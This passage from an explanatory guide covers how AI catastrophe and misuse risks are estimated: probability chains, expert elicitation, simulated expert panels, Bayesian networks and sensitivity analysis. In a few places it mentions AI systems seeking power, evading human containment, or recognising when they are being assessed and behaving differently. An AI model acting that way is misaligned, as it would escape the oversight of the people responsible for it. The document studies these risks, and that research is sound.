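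The Analytica model shows the same effect with Carlsmith's numbers. As a visitor adds uncertainty around his six estimates, the median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly changes. The effect reverses if the chain is made of steps needed for survival instead of catastrophe. If survival needs two steps, and each is equally likely to have a 1% or an 81% chance of happening, the median risk of catastrophe is above 99%. The median is therefore a poor measure of the risk, because being less sure of the inputs can't make the world both much safer and much more dangerous.

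The method suits the question about aliens better. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord wanted to know how likely it is that we are alone, meaning that the number of other civilisations is below one. A few scenarios with very many civilisations can make the average number huge even if the most likely number is zero. Greater uncertainty about the inputs does raise the chance of a very low number, and they wanted to estimate that chance.

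The two-step example also assumed that the uncertain chances are independent. Without that assumption, the rule is:

mean of the product = mean of the first × mean of the second + covariance

The covariance measures how far the two chances rise and fall together. If they are always equal, the risk is 0.01% in half of the cases and 65.6% in the other half, so the mean is 32.8%. If one is always high when the other is low, the risk is 0.81% in every case, so the mean is also 0.81%. Between these extremes, the mean can be anywhere from 0.81% to 32.8%, but the median stays at 0.81%.

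This kind of correlation remains even when each estimate is properly conditional. Two estimates can still be wrong in the same direction, for example because AI is generally harder to control than the forecaster thinks.

Bates's simulation breaks such links by mixing different people's answers. One reader of the essay imagined an optimist who gives 10% for each of six steps and a pessimist who gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million for the optimist and 94% for the pessimist, with a mean of 47%. If a computer picks randomly between their answers at each step, the mean falls to 2.6%, even though the answers themselves are the same.

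The same thing happened to some extent in the real survey. When Bates kept each respondent's six answers together, the ordinary mean rose from 9.6% to 17.3%, close to the original 18.7%. Bates thought a difference of this size didn't matter much for risks that are uncertain by a factor of ten or more. But using the ordinary mean and keeping the answers together removes nearly all of the reduction, so the 1.6% reflects how Bates averaged the answers more than it reflects the risk from AI.

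Bates's advice to find out whether we face a low or a high risk still holds despite this criticism. In the two-step example, learning that the first step has an 81% chance would raise the estimated risk from 16.8% to 33%, and learning that it has a 1% chance would lower it to 0.4%. If those two risks call for different policies, research into which one we face could be very valuable. In Bates's simulation, one of the most informative questions was whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take power.

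### Drawing a network instead

A fixed chain cannot separately represent alternative routes to the same event. A game developer's online calculator lets users draw their own network of claims connected with AND, OR and NOT. They set the probabilities of the outermost claims with sliders, and the calculator works out the rest.

In an invented example, AGI arrives if existing methods keep improving (50%), OR researchers make new breakthroughs (30%), OR an entirely new approach replaces today's (20%). If these are independent, the chance that at least one happens is:

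1 − (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8) = 72%

Disaster also requires that nobody works out how to make AI pursue the goals people intend (40%) and that people can't keep the resulting systems under control (30%). The result is 0.72 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 8.6%.

Users can also allow for things they haven't thought of. A "leniency" slider adds an unnamed extra way for a claim to be true, and a "skepticism" slider adds an unnamed extra condition it must meet. Setting leniency to 5% on the final claim raises the risk from 8.6% to 13.2%. Carlsmith had to make this kind of correction outside his chain.

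The network still can't represent correlations. If the three routes to AGI tend to succeed in the same futures, 72% is too high, and in the extreme case the figure should be 50%. The developer left correlations out to make users give a causal reason for every connection. But he found it hard to build useful networks himself, because people don't naturally set out their beliefs this way.

Two people with different networks may also have few claims in common, which makes their answers hard to compare. A fixed chain makes comparison easier. In Bates's survey, the 14 respondents who called themselves experts had a total of 29.6%, compared with 18.7% for the whole group. Their averages were close on most steps, but on whether AI would go on to disempower humanity, the experts averaged 76% and the whole group 57%. Putting the experts' 76% into the whole group's chain raises its total to 24.9%,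 more than half the way to the experts' figure. The two groups could therefore skip most of the chain and argue about whether AI could be contained. A fixed chain only helps if both sides accept its steps, and some of Carlsmith's reviewers didn't.

Once people have found the step they disagree about, the calculator can't help them settle the disagreement, because it multiplies whatever probability they enter, whether 57% or 76%. To justify moving a slider, they need evidence from elsewhere, such as experiments on whether AI systems seek power or behave differently when they know they are being tested. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) matches Carlsmith's steps to a similar set of claims and examines the evidence for some of them.

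## Estimating misuse risk before a model is released

Before releasing a model, developers can collect some of the evidence for their probabilities of deliberate misuse by testing whether the model can do things attackers would find useful. But a developer who learns that a model solves 55% of a set of hacking puzzles doesn't know how many more attacks will succeed or how much they will cost.

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published the method of comparing yearly damage with and without AI in December 2025. To estimate damage from a model's score, Murray and colleagues ask experts how each part of the damage estimate would change if attackers had a model with that score.

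### Small changes that multiply

For one type of attack, the calculation has four factors:

expected yearly damage = attacking groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

In this invented example, AI attracts some new groups, lets every group attack more often and makes each attempt more likely to work.

| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
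| Attempts per group each year | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1 million | 1 |
| Expected yearly damage | $10 million | $28.8 million | 2.88 |

AI adds $18.8 million a year to the damage. The largest of the three changes would raise the damage by only 60% on its own, but the three together nearly triple it.

Errors in the multipliers also compound. If each of the three multipliers is too high by a factor of 1.2, the total is too high by a factor of 1.73. The correct total is then $16.7 million, of which AI adds $6.7 million to the $10 million baseline. If each multiplier is too low by the same factor, the correct total is $49.8 million and AI adds $39.8 million. Fairly small errors in each multiplier therefore produce about a threefold range in the total, and about a sixfold range in the added harm because the same baseline is subtracted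 from both totals.

Independent errors would typically combine to a factor of only about 1.4, but one person's errors may well all go in the same direction, as with Carlsmith's steps. An error in the baseline also changes the result by the same factor. If the baseline were really 200 groups, AI would add $37.6 million.

### SaferAI's six steps

Estimating misuse risk starts with choosing which attacks to model. Murray and colleagues describe an attack by who carries it out, its target and its method. Their lists give 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they keep those that are common, realistic and likely to change with AI. This favours attacks with a historical record and leaves out new kinds that only AI would make possible. They think that is acceptable for a 12-month forecast.

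The second step is to split each scenario into the four factors. The chance of success usually has to be split again, because an attacker has to get through several stages. If three stages have success rates of 50%, 40% and 25%, the whole attack succeeds 5% of the time. An AI system that raises each rate by 17% of its value brings the total to 8%. With ten stages, raising each rate by less than 5% of its value would produce the same relative increase. Finer splits give experts narrower questions and show which stage holds attackers back. But each split risks leaving out a route that an attacker could take, so the team stops splitting once an expert can reasonably estimate each stage.

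Third, the team estimates the baseline from past attacks and published statistics, mostly from before attackers made much use of AI, and asks an expert to review it. To test the review, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one expert, and he objected to all three. This is good evidence that he read them carefully, though it doesn't show that the other nine were right. The records are poor because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often don't disclose attacks.

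The fourth step is to pick a measurable indicator of how much an AI system would help. The team considered trials with human participants, attempts by specialists to misuse the model, and reports of real incidents, but chose benchmarks because they are cheap to run on every new model. A suitable benchmark must be relevant to the attack and still contain tasks that the best models fail.

Experts then link the benchmark to the factors. They estimate what value each factor would have if a certain task were the hardest one the AI could reliably solve, and repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. A panel might put the chance of success at 5% if the AI can solve only the easiest task, 8% if it can solve the middle one and 15% if it can solve the hardest. A developer can then look up the estimates that match a new model's score without calling the panel together again.

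Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the answers. Each run picks one expert and draws every factor from that person's ranges. This avoids mixing different people's answers, which pulled down the result in Bates's survey. But the simulation doesn't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although a more reliable attack would probably attract more attackers.

### The nine cyber models

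In their cyber report, Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited joined a Delphi panel, in which people make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. The panel made estimates for only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small companies, because that model alone required 50 estimates from each expert in each round. SaferAI estimates that one such model costs about $10,000 and takes about eight weeks.

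For the other eight, the team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five invented cybersecurity specialists and had it answer as each of them. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The team also used the simulated experts on the ransomware model to compare them with the panel. On probabilities, the two groups differed by less than 6% on average and never by more than 15%. On quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the factors widened the gap, and the panel's increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The panel's average increase was above the middle half of its own results, so a few very damaging possibilities account for much of it.

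In seven of the nine models, attackers with the best AI of October 2025 caused more expected damage than attackers without AI. Amateur phishing had the largest increase. The estimated damage was much higher still for a hypothetical AI that could reliably do every task in the benchmarks. The increases weren't consistently larger for either skilled or unskilled attackers.

To see which factor mattered most, the team compared the logarithms of the multipliers. By this measure, the chance of success accounts for 44% of the increase in the invented example above, the number of attempts for 38% and the number of groups for 17%. In SaferAI's models the shares varied so much that no factor was the main cause overall, though the number of attempts per attacker never had the largest share.

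In the other two models, espionage by top states and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. One reason the simulated experts gave is that unreliable tools can mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But part of the reduction comes from how the simulation turns ranges into averages. For quantities, it uses:

average = (lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) ÷ 6

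Suppose the baseline for some quantity is a best guess of 100 with a range from 50 to 450, which gives an average of 150. A simulated expert thinks AI raises the best guess to 110 but gives a narrower range, from 80 to 140. The average falls to 110, so AI seems to lower the risk even though the expert thinks it helps attackers. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. The two reductions are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders attackers.

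The choice of benchmarks is a major reason not to rely on the exact numbers. There were two: Cybench, which contains 40 puzzles of the kind used in hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The best scores at the time were 55% and 12.5% respectively. Neither benchmark tests how well an AI system can deceive people, so they barely measure phishing, the scenario with the largest increase. A member of the team said in an online discussion that relying on two benchmarks was probably the work's main limitation. Some experts had complained that the task they were shown had little to do with the factor they were supposed to estimate.

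Benchmarks also become too easy as models improve. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that evaluations meant to stay difficult for years "are saturated in months". Once a model can do every task, SaferAI's map gives the same risk for that model and all better ones, and experts have to start again with harder tasks.

In the same discussion, a critic doubted that multiplying many small estimates is better than asking experts directly how much damage to expect. The multiplication leaves out two effects: very profitable attacks could sharply increase the number of attackers, and heavy losses would push companies to improve their defences. The team member replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from, but accepted that errors in combining the answers might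 cancel the benefit. The critic's strongest point was that experts who agree on the narrow questions but disagree about the total must disagree with the model's structure, and the method hides that disagreement.

### GovAI's estimates

Two reports from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) start from a hypothetical test result instead of a benchmark score. One of them, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and that a study of operational risk also finds a significant effect. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, which GovAI equates to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage.

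These figures are averages over very different years. If the 10,000 deaths come from the extra half a percentage point, an average epidemic of this kind would kill about 2 million people. More than 99 years out of 100 would have no such epidemic. Subject experts and forecasters who reviewed the report reached similar median ranges, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) study malware that spreads by itself and damages data. They argue that one technical task is much harder than the rest and is the main obstacle keeping less skilled attackers from launching major worms. They then consider what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to complete that task within three months. Their risk model multiplies attackers' ability, their willingness and the likely damage, and gives an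 extra $1–10 billion of damage a year from the first major worm. By comparison, they estimate that the two major worms of 2017 did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage.

They also tried the critic's alternative by asking cybersecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records to estimate the total risk directly. These direct estimates rose roughly three- to fivefold. The two approaches agree on the order of magnitude, which gives some reassurance about the multiplication. But the check is not independent, because the respondents had read an earlier version of the report, and it is small, with only 17 to 21 respondents in each round. The respondents also disagreed a lot about how willing states would be to attack and how capable mid-level attackers are, so some of the agreement on the total may come from differences that cancel out.

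The biological estimate is at least 12 times larger in dollars, but the risk isn't necessarily 12 times more urgent, because the estimate depends on a different test result and values each death at about $12 million. Both estimates also assume that a model meets a given condition. If a developer thought there was a 20% chance that a model met the condition in the worm report, the expected extra damage would be $0.2–2 billion a year.

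SaferAI and, by default, Halstead and Righetti assume that attackers can use everything a model can do. But a developer may release the model with safeguards that some attackers can't get round. If safeguards stopped half of the groups in the invented example from getting any help, the added damage would fall from $18.8 million to $9.4 million. The median respondents in the worm survey thought that safeguards and giving defenders the model four months early would each reduce the risk, but they disagreed about how much. Defenders can also use AI, so modelling attackers alone can't show whether AI will make cybercrime better or worse overall. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* leaves that question open.

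### Berkeley's Bayesian network

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, propose using Bayesian networks to combine many kinds of evidence. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run from each uncertain quantity to those it influences, and the probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities pointing to it.

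Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model is very useful to attackers. If it is, each of two stages in an attack succeeds 60% of the time, and if it isn't, each succeeds 20% of the time. The chance that both succeed is:

0.3 × 0.6² + 0.7 × 0.2² = 13.6%

Multiplying the two stages' average success rates, 32% each, would leave out their covariance and give only 10.2%.

The network can also take in new evidence. Suppose very useful models pass a certain test 80% of the time and other models pass it 20% of the time. If this model passes, the chance that it is very useful rises from 30% to 63%, and the chance that both stages succeed rises to 24%.

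SaferAI also uses a Bayesian network, but a simple one in which each stage depends only on the previous stage and a benchmark score. Jackson and colleagues would like a network that combines benchmarks, attempts to misuse the model and information about real threats, and that is updated as evidence arrives. This would require many more estimates. A quantity with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024 unless the forecaster makes simplifying assumptions. SaferAI already struggled to find enough experts for its simpler network.

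The Berkeley proposal is meant to help decide when a risk becomes unacceptable. Companies' current thresholds often use phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which people can interpret very differently. Jackson and colleagues use phishing as an example to show how to divide a threat into measurable parts, but they don't propose a single numerical limit.

### What trials can measure

Reports of real attacks are one check on these estimates. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI agent in 2025 to extort data from 17 organisations in a month. They also cite Anthropic's finding that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in a state-sponsored espionage campaign. The second case fits badly with SaferAI's result that AI made top-level espionage less damaging. But neither case shows what the attackers would have achieved without AI, so we can't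 calculate a multiplier from them.

Hong and colleagues made that comparison in a randomised laboratory trial of 153 novices, reported in February 2026. Some of the novices could use mid-2025 AI models. On the main outcome, 5.2% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded with AI and five without it.

The difference is in the opposite direction from what GovAI assumes in its scenario, but with so few successes it could easily be chance. By a standard calculation, the result is compatible with effects ranging from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI nearly tripling it. Applying that range to the chance of success in the invented example, with nothing else changed, gives yearly damage of about $2 million to $28 million. The trial would have needed more than 300 people in each group to have an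 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%.

The trial is more informative about large absolute gains. Its data are compatible with anything from AI lowering the success rate by about 10 percentage points to raising it by about 7. A 10-point gain, like the one in GovAI's bioterrorism scenario, therefore looks unlikely for those models and novices, although the trial and the scenario don't measure exactly the same thing.

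The trial is much weaker evidence about later models. It measured only one generation of AI, so it doesn't show how quickly the help grows as models improve. SaferAI's simulated experts often predicted that risk would rise sharply once AI got past a particular bottleneck. If they are right, a trial held shortly before that point would find little effect. The trial also tested novices, so it doesn't show how much AI would help people who already have some of the skills.

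The worm report is an example of how quickly such evidence can become outdated. In a survey that ended in January 2026, the median expert expected AI to meet the report's condition in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. After Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, Halstead and Righetti wrote that both dates looked conservative. They hadn't tested the model in depth but found it hard to rule out that a version without safeguards would already meet the condition. AI may not improve at biology at the same pace as at hacking, but a developer releasing a new model in late 2026 would need a new trial to know.

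## Setting the inputs and finding which ones matter

Builders rarely have a study that measures the exact number they need, so they usually take it from data gathered for another purpose, ask experts, or rely on their own judgement. The finished calculator shows each input as a number beside a slider, so visitors can't tell which kind of source it came from unless the builder labels it.

The AI 2027 timelines models used all three sources:

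| Input | Value | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | Measurement (METR, early 2025) |
| Extra time before AI can work without ready-made tests | 18.3 months | Expert judgement (forecasters at FutureSearch, 2025) |
| Highest target horizon that wouldn't be surprising | 4,000 hours | Author's guess (Jurkovic, 2025) |

Many inputs mix these sources. The first doubling time in the same work is a judgement based on measured trends. A builder who derives an attacker's chance of success from a measured benchmark score is also making a judgement. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues concluded in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) that benchmarks mostly indicate whether an ability exists, not how likely or harmful its use would be. A fair label therefore identifies the weakest step between the source and the input. It also needs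 a range and a date, since old values can mislead. For example, Cotra's 2020 estimate of progress in algorithms was too slow.

Data on real attacks may become less useful over time. As AI becomes part of ordinary hacking, what attackers achieve without AI will be harder to measure, and builders may need new trials just to set that baseline.

Labels also help counter people's tendency to give too much weight to numbers, especially precise-looking ones. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) warns about this bias. For example, "18.3 months" sounds better founded than "about a year and a half" even when both express the same guess.

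### Asking experts

The best-known procedure for expert elicitation is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual steps. Experts read the same briefing and separately write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary, including the arguments for high and low values, and the experts revise their answers, repeating the process until the answers settle. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. SaferAI's panel used a variant with a group discussion, and Murray and colleagues added questions designed to reduce overconfidence.

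A three-round study typically takes three to four months. The safety assessment of five American nuclear plants, published in 1990, involved several hundred experts and took several years.

MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi study of AI risks in late 2025. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes three anonymous rounds in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk. They judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030 if current trends continue. A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm.

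GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warned against adding up the 18 risks because the categories overlap. If each risk had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%, if the risks were independent, but 10% if they were 18 descriptions of the same event.

A Delphi study normally counts everyone's answer equally. Roger Cooke's method, published in 1991, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organiser asks about quantities in the experts' own field whose true values the organiser knows but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value, chosen so that the expert sees a 5% chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.

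With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below their low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert with two misses at each end and the rest evenly split scores 0.62, while one with four misses at each end scores 0.006. The method multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, so that experts can't get a high weight by giving uselessly wide ones. It also usually drops experts who score below a cutoff. If these two experts' ranges were equally narrow and neither was dropped, the first would get about 100 times the weight of the second.

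The weighting doesn't always change the result much. Lorenz and Fritz revisited a 2019 study in which 22 specialists used Cooke's method to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, the weighted median was close to the median with equal weights.

For AI timelines, the bigger problem is that test questions must be about the past or the near future. An organiser can test how well experts predict next year's benchmark scores, but predicting those scores mostly requires knowing current trends. Predicting AGI also requires knowing whether those trends will last and whether they measure the right thing.

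Surveys by the research group AI Impacts show how weak the connection between short-term and long-term forecasts can be. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares AI researchers' answers in 2022 and 2023. The expected dates for 32 specific tasks, most of them less than ten years away, moved earlier by one year on average. The expected date for AI outperforming people at every task moved earlier by 13 years, and the date for the automation of every occupation by 48 years. Testing the short-term forecasts would hardly have distinguished the 2022 answers from the 2023 answers, even though the long-term forecasts were far apart.

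### How the wording changes the answer

The 2023 survey also shows how much forecasts depend on the question asked. Grace and colleagues asked some of their 2,778 respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

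Occupations consist of tasks, so AI that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are 69 years apart, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, and thinking through examples may have made people more cautious. Some may also have estimated when companies would actually replace their workers, although the question asked only when that would be feasible.

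The gap persisted in the next survey in the series, which researchers answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports dates of 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. Only about 10% of the people invited responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

Even the 2047 date combines answers to two wordings of the question. Half of the respondents to the 2023 survey gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it happening. The other half gave the chance of it happening within fixed numbers of years, such as 10, 20 or 50. The first group's answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues didn't know which wording was more accurate, so they weighted both equally. A builder who labels an input only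 "expert survey" therefore omits an important detail, which is the question the experts answered.

People who report survey results can also misstate the question. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a regular survey of AI experts, describes the correction of one such error. The institute had reported a 23% probability of a "rapid" AI progress scenario by 2030. It had asked the experts what share of the panel would say that this scenario was the closest match, and the average answer was 23%. An expert could give that answer either because they are certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario or because they see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it. A risk model should treat those two beliefs very differently.

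An average can also hide disagreement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of experts on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famously hard math problems, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave it a chance of at least 81%, and another quarter gave it no more than 30%. A builder who enters a single value of 55% would misrepresent both groups. A better approach would be to run the model with each group's answer, or to draw from the experts' individual answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

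### Language models as stand-in experts

Because human panels are slow and expensive, some researchers use language models in place of experts, as SaferAI did for most of its cyber models. Lorenz and Fritz tested this on questions with known answers. They gave panels of five simulated specialists the success rates of various AI agents on hacking benchmarks, withheld one rate, and asked the panels to estimate it. Panels running on GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, were off by about 4.5 to 6 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other agents' rates gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

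The panels could use what they knew about existing AI systems. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the estimates became almost useless. A panel asked about a future system has much less to recognise.

The simulated experts' uncertainty estimates were also poor. The ranges they gave as plausible contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. A Monte Carlo simulation that drew from such ranges would probably produce too narrow a forecast, even if the central estimates were good.

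Lorenz and Fritz then compared simulated panels with human ones. Two human panels disagreed by 16.6 points on average about how often attackers with AI would succeed in developing malware. The GPT-5.1 panel was within 5 points of one of them, and the Claude panel within 13. The simulated panels did worse on open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, and on long-range forecasts. Their median forecast for sea-level rise from the ice sheets by 2050 under strong warming was about 65 millimetres, compared with 120 for the human experts.

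Agreement among five simulated specialists running on one language model is weak evidence and shouldn't be treated like agreement among five people. In the ransomware comparison, specialists running on the same language model differed by only 0.5 points after seeing a summary of each other's answers, but the same specialist's answers still differed by 4.4 points across language models. Builders should therefore at least compare several language models.

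Simulated panels are useful for finding badly worded questions, because researchers can read the reasoning and ask again. In one case, the briefing gave a 30% chance that a ransomware victim pays and an average payment of $550,000. The question was about the size of the payment, but four of the five specialists in each panel multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

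*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) found that language models' estimates of population statistics were useful on familiar topics but poor on specialised health data. Letting the models search the web made the more accurate ones worse. Jackson and colleagues also see a circularity in using AI to estimate the risks of AI, which could get worse if models learn to recognise when people are assessing them. For now, simulated experts seem good enough for a first draft of a model with hundreds of inputs, but they seem weakest on the unfamiliar, long-range questions that AI forecasts depend on.

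### Finding the inputs that matter

Suppose a model multiplies three independent inputs, A, B and C. Each is lognormal, with its uncertainty measured in orders of magnitude. A standard deviation of 1 means that about two-thirds of the values lie within a factor of ten of the median.

| Quantity | Standard deviation | Variance | Share of variance | 90% range, either side of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
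| A | 0.3 | 0.09 | 7% | factor of 3.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 19% | factor of 6.6 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 75% | factor of 44 |
| A × B × C | 1.16 | 1.34 | 100% | factor of 80 |

Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms, so the variances of those logarithms also add. C's standard deviation is twice B's, which makes its variance four times as large, and C accounts for three-quarters of the total variance. The 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations each way, which is a factor of 10^(1.645 × 1.16), or about 80.

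The builder can use these shares to see where more research would help. Learning A and B exactly would narrow the range from a factor of 80 to a factor of 44. Halving C's standard deviation, with A and B as uncertain as before, would narrow it to a factor of 18.

The simplest form of sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time. Here, moving an input from its median to the top of its 90% range multiplies the answer by 3.1, 6.6 or 44, which gives the same ranking. But the effect of one input often depends on the others. In the AI 2027 horizon model, for example, the choice of target matters much less when doublings speed up, so a builder who tested it with only one kind of curve would misjudge its importance. Changing all the inputs together, as a Monte Carlo simulation does, avoids this.

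Both methods depend on ranges that reflect how uncertain each input really is. If the builder were overconfident about C and gave it a standard deviation of 0.3, C's share would fall to 21%, and B would appear to matter most, with 58%. An input with no range, such as the 10% reduction in doubling time in the original AI 2027 model, gets a share of zero however much it affects the result.

The third form of sensitivity analysis replaces an equation, because changing a model's inputs doesn't reveal what its equations leave out. For example, the model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, with Lifland's median inputs, predicts the superhuman coder about five years later than the earlier AI 2027 horizon model did. New input values account for about two of those years. The other three come mostly from changes to how the model represents research, such as including computing power for experiments.

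Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different structures and comparing them. The models may give different estimates of the total damage but all show one safeguard reducing it more than another, and that can be enough for a decision. Weather forecasters also average their models, giving more weight to those that have predicted well. Models of AI risk have little record to base such weights on, so the weights would be another judgement.

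### Inputs that move together

The calculation above assumed that A, B and C are independent. Now suppose B and C have a correlation of 0.5, so that when one is high the other tends to be high too. The variance gains an extra term:

0.3² + 0.5² + 1² + 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 1.84

The 90% range widens from a factor of about 80 on either side of the median to a factor of about 170. The median stays the same, but the mean rises from 35 times the median to 131 times. Leaving out this correlation would therefore make an estimate of expected damage almost four times too low. With a correlation of −0.5, the range would narrow to a factor of 32.

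Correlation also makes it harder to say how much each input matters. Learning B first would remove 54% of the variance, because B is also evidence about C, but learning it after A and C would remove only 10%. One solution is the Shapley value, which averages an input's contribution over every order in which the builder could learn the inputs. It gives A 5%, B 32% and C 63%. If B is much easier to measure than C, it may be better to study B first, though a builder would not guess this from the shares in the table.

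Most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, which Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified". For example, a system that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at helping it avoid detection. But the number of possible links grows quickly as inputs are added. Five inputs have 10 pairs, ten have 45, and the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model have 528. Its developers link only some of these pairs.

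Touzet and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks where the builder can say what causes what, and copulas otherwise. A copula is a function that describes how inputs vary together, separately from the range of each one. It lets a builder keep the experts' ranges and add the links between inputs afterwards, but choosing the right copula is difficult, and each link adds another number to estimate. Jackson and colleagues see this as a reason to keep models small. A builder who has no data on a link can at least run the model with the inputs independent and again with them strongly correlated, and publish both results.

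### What the sliders hide

Visitors to an online calculator can usually change the numbers but not the equations. The AI Futures Model also lets them choose a different shape for the time horizon trend, but they can't add a missing cause or remove a link between two inputs. A slider can also change more than its label describes. In Davidson's model, widening the gap made early automation easier.

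Default values influence visitors too. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a numbered wheel in front of people, then asked them what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. This effect is called anchoring. The experiment didn't involve a calculator, so the effect of a slider may be larger or smaller, but people have a better reason to stay close to a default that an expert chose than to a number on a wheel.

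When a model multiplies its inputs, small shifts towards the defaults compound. Suppose a calculator uses Carlsmith's six estimates as its defaults, and a visitor who hadn't seen them would have given 90% to every step, for a total risk of 53%. If seeing the defaults moves each answer halfway towards Carlsmith's, the calculator shows 20%. If the visitor sets only the first two sliders to 90% and leaves the rest at their defaults, it shows 8%. In both cases the visitor may think of the result as their own estimate.

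A builder could reduce this effect by asking for the visitor's estimates before showing the defaults, or by offering the settings of several people who disagree. Showing how many inputs the visitor has left unchanged would also help. Someone who changes three of the AI Futures Model's 33 parameters has still accepted the default values for the other 30.

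## Checking a model that few events can test

A visitor who sets every slider carefully can still get a wrong date, either because the program contains a mistake or because it does what its author wanted but the world works differently. Modellers usually call checking the program for mistakes *verification* and comparing the model with the world *validation*. Anyone who can read code can verify a program today, but validation depends on events, and few of the events that could test a model's forecast for 2030 have happened so far.

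A model can pass one check and fail the other. For example, a program that correctly multiplies 6 doublings by 5.5 months will still give the wrong date if AI needs 12 doublings.

### Why a correct prediction isn't proof

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, object to the words "verification" and "validation" for models of groundwater and rock chemistry. American agencies were using these models to judge whether a site could hold nuclear waste safely. To verify a claim is to show that it's true, which they think is possible only in a closed system such as a mathematical proof. A groundwater model is an open system because its builders know the inputs only partly, they simplify the rock, and something they left out can change the result.

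If such a model predicts wrongly, at least one of its assumptions is wrong, but the builder may not be able to tell which. A correct prediction is harder to interpret, because quite different models can give the same answer and two errors in one model can cancel out. It supports the model without proving it, and the support is stronger when the model has made many correct predictions of different kinds.

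They also cite evidence that a good fit to the past can mislead. In a review of five studies that compared earlier groundwater forecasts with what happened later, none of the models had predicted accurately. Usually the builders had misunderstood the system, or conditions had changed unexpectedly.

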